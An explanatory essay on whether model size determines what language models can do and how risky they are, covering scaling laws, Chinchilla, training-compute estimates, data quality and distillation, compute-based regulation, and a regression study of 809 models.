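# Does Model Size Determine What AI Can Do, and How Dangerous It Is?

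## Two questions about model size, and the terms they need

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Its behaviour comes from a long list of numbers, which a developer sets by training the model on text rather than by writing rules. When people call a model small or large, they usually mean the length of this list, which ranges from a few hundred million numbers to a trillion or more. Sometimes they instead mean the amount of calculation used to train the model.

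People arguing about AI often confuse two claims about model size. The capability claim is that size is the main factor in what a model can do, such as write software, solve equations or find a security hole in a website. The risk claim is that size is the main factor in how much harm to expect from the model. The risk claim doesn't follow from the capability claim, though someone may think it does because a system that can do more can also do more damage. Explaining why it doesn't follow requires some terms.

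### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs (such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem) and penalises bad ones.

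Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a short rule gives a good estimate:

$$C = 6ND$$

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gets the 6 by counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N per token. The count leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, so the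 estimate is too low for very long passages.

For a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²² FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at top speed. The training run would therefore need about 320 A100s for a week, and more in practice, because chips rarely reach top speed.

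If another developer trains the same 10-billion-parameter design on 30 trillion tokens, training compute rises thirtyfold to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the two models are still the same size by parameter count. A model with fewer parameters can even take more compute to train than one with more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include estimates for several small models, without naming them. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but its developer used 36 trillion tokens, and training took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.7 times as much.

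The parameter count is also ambiguous in two ways. A minor ambiguity is whether it includes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can work on. Kaplan and colleagues left them out, while the "Chinchilla" study of 2022 counted them, according to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). A much more important one is whether the count covers all parameters or only the active ones, which take part in processing a single token. The two counts differ in mixtures of experts, a design that many large models now use. These models hold many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of them. In an example from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a layer has 128 experts and each token uses 4. The active share of the whole model is higher than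 4 in 128, because the active parameters also include parts that every token passes through.

For a mixture of experts, the N in the rule has to be the active parameter count, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, uses that count. A model with 1 trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, takes about as much computation per token to train as an ordinary "dense" model with 40 billion. Which number better describes the model's size depends on why one is asking, because the total determines how much memory it needs and the active count determines how much computation each token takes.

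Compute is the better single measure of size because it covers both parameters and data, but it doesn't measure data quality. Training a model on a trillion tokens of careful textbooks gives the same C as training it on a trillion tokens of spam. C also leaves out post-training, because it is calculated from the pre-training tokens. In 2024 this made little difference to the total. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent of pre-training compute, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Developers have since come to rely much more on post-training to improve their models.

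C also excludes inference compute, the computation a trained model performs each time it answers, which is about 2N operations per token. Many current models write out long stretches of reasoning before they reply, which adds to the total. A 10-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, the same as a model ten times larger that writes 1,000. A small model can make up for some of what it lacks in size by reasoning at greater length, and its training compute does not reflect this.

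### What "main determinant" can mean

Both claims call size the "main" determinant of something, and that phrase has at least three meanings.

A person may want to know what explains the differences among all models. To find out, they can collect a few hundred, from student projects to flagship products, and measure how much of the variation in test scores is associated with variation in compute. Another person may want to know why the best models improve from year to year. Possible causes include bigger training runs, more inference compute, and algorithmic progress, which means improvements in method or data that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. A developer or regulator deciding what to do wants to know what changes most when one factor is altered and the rest stay fixed.

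These questions can have quite different answers. Among people aged three to thirty, age is associated with much of the difference in sprinting speed. But age has nothing to do with why the 100-metre record has fallen over the past century, and an adult who wants to run faster will gain more from a good coach than from getting a year older.

The answer about all models also depends on which models are in the collection. If their compute varies a millionfold and their data are of similar quality, compute will seem to explain nearly all the differences in what they can do. Among models whose compute differs by at most a factor of three, it will explain very little, even though training works the same way. The companies with the most compute also tend to have the best researchers and data, so a simple correlation attributes to compute some of the effect of better researchers and data.

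Because C = 6ND, raising the number of parameters (N) also changes the amount of training text (D), the compute (C), or both. If the parameters double and the text stays the same, the compute doubles, but if the compute is fixed, the model gets half the text. "A bigger model, all else equal" could describe either experiment, and the one with half the text can easily produce a worse model.

So the kind of evidence matters. A survey of hundreds of models gives evidence about the differences among them all, the record of a few flagship releases about what moved the frontier, and an experiment that trains one model in two ways about the effect of a single change. Size could be the main factor in one of these and not in another without contradiction.

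### From capability to risk

A model's risk is the harm to expect from it, given how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. At least five factors affect this risk.

Capability is what the model can do when someone uses it well, which includes giving it a good scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools, divides up the work and checks results. Propensity is what the model tends to do. Two models may be equally able to write a fraudulent email, yet one almost always declines while the other complies at once. Access is who can use the model and on what terms. Users may be the staff of a single firm, customers of a service that the developer monitors, or, with an open-weight model, anyone who downloads its parameters, which they can then run and modify. Safeguards are the barriers around the model, such as filters on its outputs, bans on abusive accounts and security against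 theft. The last component is exposure, which is how many people could be harmed and how well they can protect themselves or recover. These components overlap somewhat. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its propensity but is meant as a safeguard.

A chip company might run one of the world's most capable models on a network with no outside connection, where a dozen engineers use it to check circuit designs and one of them reads every output before anybody acts on it. A gang might download a far weaker model that fits on a laptop, fine-tune it on the scripts of successful scams, and have it write to thousands of pensioners whose bank doesn't refund scam losses. The gang's model would score lower on any test of ability, but it is the one that would cost people their savings.

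The capability claim concerns one of the five components. Even if size determined capability exactly, the other four could still vary. To infer the risk claim from the capability claim, one needs the extra premise that the other four stay roughly constant or rise with capability.

That premise has some support. Heim and Koessler point out that many skills, such as automated hacking, can be used for harm as easily as for good, and that people will use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so more is at stake when it fails. But they add that a more capable model may also be more accurate and harder to trick, and so fail less often, and they think nobody has the data to say which effect is stronger. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) describes a case the premise cannot handle, in which two models have the same training compute but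 only one has had safety training. Judged by FLOP alone, they are equally risky, although the one with safety training is plainly safer.

Heim and Koessler describe the link between compute and risk as a chain in which compute correlates with loss (the model's error in predicting text), loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so the link weakens with each step. As an example with invented numbers, suppose size correlates with capability at 0.8 and capability with risk at 0.5. If the relations are linear and size affects risk only through capability, then size correlates with risk at 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so size would account for 64 percent of the variation in capability but only 16 percent of the variation in risk. A person could therefore be right that size predicts capability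 well and badly wrong that it predicts risk well.

Without assuming that size is related to risk only through capability, the same two correlations are compatible with a correlation between size and risk anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. Size may also lead to harm in other ways, which could put the correlation towards the upper end of that range. For instance, Hooker notes that larger models tend to memorise more of the rare items in their training data, which raises the chance that they leak private information.

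### Who holds which view

The capability claim has a long history in the field. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that using more computation has regularly worked better than trying to build human knowledge into the program. Kaplan and colleagues quantified the idea with scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a language model's error to its size, data and compute. They concluded that performance "depends most strongly on scale". By scale they meant parameters, data and compute together, so their result does not support judging a model by its parameter count alone.

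In the best-known defence of size as a guide to risk, Heim and Koessler claim only that training compute is the best initial filter available for picking out models that deserve a closer look, chiefly because a developer can estimate it before training starts and cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. They also call it "a very crude proxy for risk". In a first-pass ranking of possible measures, they rate its correlation with risk as medium and that of parameter count as low to medium. Hooker thinks even the filter is a mistake as governments have built it, because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and because risk depends as much on the whole system around a model as on the model itself. The two sides disagree about whether the link between compute and risk is close and stable enough to build rules on.

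The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. The European Commission, which enforces those duties, describes training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". If the risk claim is roughly right, the threshold lets a regulator identify the models worth inspecting before their training finishes. Otherwise, the law places extra duties on developers of harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones.

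## How smaller models overtook larger ones

### The case for scale

The case for scale began as an argument from history. In 2019 Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that methods able to use more computation eventually pull ahead, which he called the bitter lesson. He explained it mostly by economics. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now. On that assumption, the main way to improve a program is to build human knowledge into it. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available.

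That argument is about decades of research. A year later, Kaplan and colleagues offered an answer to a narrower question, how big a developer should make the next model. They found that a language model's loss follows a power law in parameters, data and compute, so each tenfold increase in one of them cuts the loss by the same percentage, as long as the other two aren't limiting the model. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the depth of the network hardly mattered. Larger models also learned more from each token. If that is right, the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train a very large model on a modest amount of text and stop well before it has learned everything it could. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text.

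Developers followed this approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

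$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can be sure which word follows "she opened the"). The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, doubling the parameters reduces the second term by about a fifth.

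The penalties are added together, so extra parameters don't reduce the data penalty, and when compute is fixed, a larger model has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways and found each time that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter, while Gopher was trained on about one.

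Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, a setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over the planned length of a run, which improves the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and measured the loss partway through runs, before the learning rate had finished falling. This made short runs look worse than they should have and distorted the trend from small training budgets to large ones. Most of their models were also tiny, many with under 100 million parameters.

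To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its text. Here is what the formula gives for the two models, using corrected constants (A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658):

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
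| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Size penalty | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Data penalty | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

The two models' training compute is closer than it looks here, since a more detailed count by Hoffmann and colleagues puts Gopher at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.031 to its loss and its larger amount of training data subtracts 0.057, for a net reduction of 0.026. Because the loss is a natural logarithm, this reduction raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token from 13.5 to 13.9 percent. But small changes in loss can go with large changes in ability. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6, with Chinchilla ahead in 51 subjects and behind in four. On BIG-bench,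 a collection of varied tasks, Gopher averaged 54.4 percent and Chinchilla 65.1. Chinchilla also beat the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on nearly every test the two had in common.

By the same constants, a developer who stuck to 300 billion tokens would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters, and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute, to match Chinchilla's performance. That figure is far beyond the sizes Hoffmann and colleagues tested, but it shows roughly how inefficiently the field had been using its compute. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of data, but those changes were small next to the change in the balance of parameters and text.

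Chinchilla was more capable than Gopher but about as likely to produce abusive text unprompted. Hoffmann and colleagues had each model generate text without a prompt and scored the output for toxicity with an automatic classifier. The mean score was 0.087 across 25,000 Chinchilla samples and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference.

The constants in the table are corrected values from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' graphs and fitted the formula again. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early because it averaged errors where it should have summed them. The published exponents also had too few digits, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 shifts the data penalty by about 13 percent. Even before rounding, the original constants implied about 70 tokens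 per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is what Hoffmann and colleagues had used. The original unrounded constants give predicted losses of 1.967 for Gopher and 1.921 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla has the lower loss with either set, though the correction nearly halves its lead.

The main finding also held up in two later checks. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original study were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays near 20 whichever count is used. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found a bias in the most popular of the three estimation methods. On Meta's data for its Llama 3 models, this method overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60 percent, but the error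 wastes only 6.5 percent of the compute because the loss changes slowly near the best balance. A developer can therefore miss the ideal ratio by half without much harm, whereas Gopher missed it by a factor of nearly twenty.

### Small models against large ones

The Chinchilla ratio of twenty tokens per parameter is the right target only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a given training budget. A company that expects millions of users also cares about the cost of running the model, which depends on its number of parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers deliberately train small models far past this ratio to get models that are cheap to run.

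Llama-3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to the newsletter AI Snake Oil. That is about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Based on the Chinchilla constants, which apply only roughly to Meta's data, Meta could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the compute by training a model of about 33 billion parameters. But that model would have cost about four times as much to run per token.

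Hooker tracked the progress of small models up to 2024 using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which anyone could submit a model. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best daily score rose from an average of 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent in two years, and a growing number of larger models scored below the best small one. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has over twenty times as many parameters. Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, beat BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5 percent as many parameters.

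Hooker's later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* uses the same pairs to argue that the relationship between compute and performance has become uncertain, and that techniques which add little training compute now drive much of the progress. The essay also criticises scaling laws because they reliably predict only the loss, while people care about performance on actual tasks. This criticism applies to the Chinchilla result too, since the formula predicted that Chinchilla would have a lower loss but couldn't have predicted its 7.6-point gain on MMLU.

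The leaderboard is weaker evidence than it looks. The best score of the day tends to rise simply because more people submit models, and the pairs match new small models with older large ones. They also mix up two meanings of "large". Putting published token counts into C = 6ND separates them:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
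| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2 | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Llama-3 8B is also better than BLOOM, but it took nearly twice as much compute to train. The result is therefore evidence against measuring size by parameters, but not against measuring it by compute. Like Gopher, BLOOM had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Aya 23 8B may be a similar case to Llama-3 8B, but Cohere hasn't published how many tokens it was trained on. An 8-billion-parameter model overtakes BLOOM's compute at about 8 trillion tokens, so if Cohere used more than that, Aya was the larger model in terms of compute.

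Llama-3 8B's win over Falcon is harder to explain by compute. Falcon used five times as much, and its 19 training tokens per parameter almost exactly matched the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. The formula predicts a loss of 1.930 for Falcon and 2.022 for Llama-3 8B, a lead for Falcon more than three times as large as Chinchilla's over Gopher. Something other than parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D) must have made up the difference.

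Still, none of these pairs compares a small model with a large one built in the same way. Meta also built Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and both score well above the 8-billion one. The largest took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about fifty times as much as the smallest. So one can believe that Llama-3 8B disproves "more compute always wins" and still think Meta was right to spend the extra compute on the larger models.

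### What makes up for size

Data quality, which training compute (C) doesn't measure, is a likely explanation. A model learns more from the same compute when spam is removed from its training data. A developer typically starts from a scrape of the web, extracts the readable text from each page, deletes duplicates and filters the rest. The filters have improved a lot. OpenWebText, from 2019, kept pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with enough upvotes, which left about 9 billion tokens. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, was filtered with a classifier that predicts which documents will improve a model.

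Small models may gain the most from cleaner training data. Hooker points out that they already learn common patterns well, and that extra size mostly helps with rare ones. If a developer removes the junk, useful patterns make up a larger share of the remaining data, so a small model can learn more of them.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data with those from better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and settings) and one public collection of text. They trained models from scratch on the different combinations of recipe and text, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while replacing the recipe reduced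 it by a factor of 3.7. Their yearly rate of 1.57 for both changes together implies a factor of about 15 over the six years, well short of the 44 given by multiplying the two separate factors.

Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for big models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which in practice works worse than using a larger collection of somewhat lower quality. The results depend on the choice of tests too. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020s collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps only because the tests resemble ordinary English web pages. The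 factor of 12 is good evidence about small models answering simple questions, but it is not safe to apply to a frontier model writing software.

In distillation, developers use one model, the teacher, to produce better training text for another, the student. In the simplest version, they send the teacher many prompts, throw out the bad answers and train the student to predict the good ones token by token. The student can also learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token that came next. A newer practice is to have the teacher rewrite ordinary web pages for pre-training, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers.

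Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied this last version in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. Their teacher, SmolLM2-1.7B, had taken about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. They trained a student with 10²² FLOP, about a tenth as much, on a mixture that was 32 percent rewritten text. When tested on how well it predicted 16 kinds of text, the student beat its teacher on ten and nearly matched it on average (0.983 bits per byte against the teacher's 0.972, where lower is better).

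That tenfold saving overstates the benefit of distillation. The student had 22 billion parameters, many more than the teacher, whose developers had kept it small by training it on about 6,500 tokens per parameter. Using a larger model with fewer tokens per parameter saves a lot of compute by itself. A fairer comparison is with an otherwise identical model trained only on natural text, which scored 1.061 (lower is better), so the rewrites improved the result by about 7 percent. The gains were much larger on mathematics and code. Training only on rewrites cut the score on code from 1.04 to 0.53.

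Part of this gain comes from the compute used to train the teacher. The budget of 10²² FLOP includes the compute used to write the new text, but not the 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP that went into training the teacher, which can be used to train any number of students. A distilled model's training compute can therefore understate the computation behind its abilities, which is a problem for any law that relies on that figure. But the teacher's compute doesn't explain all of the gain. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of natural text and used a teacher that was the same size as the student and trained only on that text. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, the student still did better than the best model trained on natural text alone.

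Mixtures of experts instead add parameters while saving computation. A router scores all the experts for each token, and the layer combines the outputs of only the highest-scoring ones. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so different experts come to handle different kinds of input. The model can store much more than a dense model that uses the same amount of computation per token.

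There is less evidence on how much training compute a mixture of experts saves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that it can match a dense model with about half the compute, but they took this figure from earlier studies and did not test it themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that the advantage shrinks as models grow, although the 2022 study kept the number of training tokens fixed, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

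### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable of these improvements don't cut the compute needed by a fixed factor, such as 2 or 12, at every scale. The benefit therefore differs between a student with one graphics card and a company with a hundred thousand.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total reduction of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of this reduction by taking a small modern transformer and undoing its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, together reduced it by a factor of only 7.9. Adding generous estimates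 from other studies for better data, mixtures of experts and better ways of splitting text into tokens still left the total below 100.

The missing savings appeared when they varied the amount of compute. They trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. Suppose the part of the loss above E shrinks as C⁻ᵖ for the old design and as C⁻ᵠ for the new one, with q larger than p. The saving from switching is then

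$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - p/q}$$

If p were, for example, four fifths of q, the saving would grow as C to the power 0.2, quadrupling with every thousandfold increase in compute. Among the models Gundlach and colleagues trained, the transformer's advantage rose from about 8 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. They extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, and got 352 times.

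The gain from switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's also depends on scale. The two recipes agree fairly well at the small budgets where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, but differ more as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the saving at 3.7 times for 2023. Improvements whose value doesn't depend on scale contribute another 2.6 times, bringing the total to about 3,360 times. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues measure each factor's share in logarithms, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total.

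The exact multipliers are uncertain because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the 352 considerably, and years of tuning LSTMs might narrow their gap with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still account for most of the total if the difference between the exponents is off by 25 percent in either direction. They also left gains from data out of the 3,360, which may explain some of the remaining difference from 22,000. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, names data quality and a few scale-dependent changes as possible sources of most of the savings.

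Both kinds of improvement can appear in a single experiment. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compared a standard transformer with one that gains parameters during training. The growing design had the better exponent, so its advantage widened with compute. The fitted curve correctly predicted the result of a run with eight times the compute of any run used to fit it. Switching to cleaner text improved performance by a constant factor instead.

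If the value of an algorithm depends on how much compute a developer has, there is no single way to divide progress between algorithms and scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress up to 2023 would have improved efficiency only about 20-fold for a developer with 10¹⁶ FLOP, but 3,360-fold for one with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Moving from the old methods on the smaller budget to the new methods on the larger one gives a total improvement of about 4.4 billion times, measured by how much compute an LSTM would have needed. Algorithms account for a factor of 20, or 13 percent of the improvement in logarithms, if the methods change first, and a factor of 3,360, or 37 percent, if the budget grows first. Both calculations are correct, and the data provide no reason to prefer either order.

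Patel and Han also argue that much of the value of model research lay in making large amounts of compute usable at all. Big training runs used to break down when numbers inside the network grew out of control or memory ran out, and many of the best-known inventions prevented this. Such an invention looks nearly worthless in a small experiment, because the run would not have broken down anyway.

Small models improved quickly partly because clean data and a good teacher model help even on a modest budget. They let an 8-billion-parameter model outperform much larger models from a year or two earlier. The companies with the most compute still stayed ahead, partly because other improvements bring larger gains at larger scale, and those companies could use clean data too.

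## How much of capability training compute explains: a study of 809 models

Comparing many models from many developers is one way to separate the effect of compute from that of better data and better engineers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It finds that compute explains about a third of the differences among all the models, but 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best ones.

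### The data and the regression

Most of the models come from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the public ranking that Hooker used. Mertens and colleagues added proprietary models and some large open ones from other collections, then searched developers' papers and web pages for the number of training tokens. They calculated each model's compute with C = 6ND. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten answer choices per question, and rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 percent.

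Because no score can go above 100 percent, equal improvements in a model can't keep adding equal numbers of points. The regression therefore uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90 percent has log-odds of 2.2. With y as the score, the regression is:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

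β₀ is a constant, and the other four terms are the possible sources of a model's performance. The compute term is the effect of scale. The period term, δ, is shared progress, meaning how much better models do in a later period than in the first one, given the same compute and the same developer. (There are three periods, each nine to twelve months long.) The developer term, ν, is a lasting advantage of one company, such as better data, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce". They estimated it separately for ten major developers and put all the others into three groups. The last term, ε, is whatever remains unexplained about a particular model, including its fine-tuning, its specialisation and luck.

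### From log-odds to test scores

The estimate of βc is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds. A model that scores 50 percent has log-odds of 0, so its log-odds rise to 0.79 and its score to 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁷⁹), or 69 percent. The same tenfold increase raises a score of 20 percent to about 35, and a score of 90 percent to 95.

Gains on other tests are similar in size. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute once models passed 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, but individual models' scores were much more scattered around the trend.

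The other terms can be converted into amounts of compute. Shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds between the first period and the last. Dividing by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a similar model from late 2024. The table shows the same conversion for the other main results.

| Difference | Equivalent factor in compute | Added log-odds | A model at 50 percent moves to |
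|---|---|---|---|
| Shared progress, first period to last | 7.5 | 0.69 | 67 percent |
| Ten times the compute | 10 | 0.79 | 69 percent |
| Efficient against inefficient model from one developer | 41 | 1.27 | 78 percent |
| Microsoft against small developers | 60.5 | 1.41 | 80 percent |
| Growth in compute of the top model | 5,000 | 2.92 | 95 percent |

The third row compares models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency, after allowing for developer and release period. The 41-fold gap between them means that a model's score is still quite uncertain even if you know its developer, release period and training compute.

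All ten major developers are estimated to have got more from their compute than small developers did, from 2.3 times as much for DeepSeek to about 60 times for Microsoft and Nvidia. The estimates for the companies best known for frontier models are too imprecise to be of much use. OpenAI's is about 10 times, but its standard error is so large that the data are compatible with no advantage.

Some of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from leaving compute out of the count. The smallest model from a major developer to pass 15 percent on MMLU-Pro in early 2023 was Google's Flan-UL2, which took 10²³·¹ FLOP to train. Nvidia's later Minitron 4B passed it with 10²¹·⁴, a fiftieth as much. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters, then distilling the original into the smaller model. The 10²¹·⁴ figure covers only the distillation. Training the original on 8 trillion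 tokens had already taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Flan-UL2.

### A third of the differences, most of the frontier

Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, to divide the variation in scores among compute, period and developer. They needed such a method because the factors overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute alone accounts for 40 percent of the variation, developer alone for 25 percent, and the two together for 50 percent. If compute is counted first, it gets 40 and developer gets the remaining 10. If developer is counted first, each gets 25. The Shapley method averages over the possible orders, which gives compute 32.5 percent and developer 17.5 percent. This is a reasonable convention for splitting the overlap, but other splits would also be consistent with the data.

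Across all 809 models, training compute explains 32 percent of the variation in capability. Another 47 percent is specific to individual models, and most of the remaining fifth reflects differences between developers rather than progress shared across the field. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45 percent.

Compute would probably have explained more than 32 percent if the collection had included fewer fine-tuned versions of the same models. The 770 models taken from the leaderboard build on only 211 base models, and the data gives each fine-tuned version the token count of its base. Versions of the same base are therefore recorded as having the same compute, so compute can't explain any difference between them.

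The figure of 80 to 90 percent applies only to the scores of the very best models. Excluding reasoning models, the top model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30.2 percent, and the top model of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6 percent, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute grew by a factor of about 5,000, which contributes 2.9. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the change of developer adds 0.3, while the model term subtracts 1.3 because Llama 2 did better than the regression predicts and GPT-4.5 did worse. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2's score to about 89 percent.

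Both results can be true because the spread among ordinary models doesn't accumulate over time. A factor of 41 between two models from one company matters a great deal when their compute is similar, but much less next to a 5,000-fold difference in compute.

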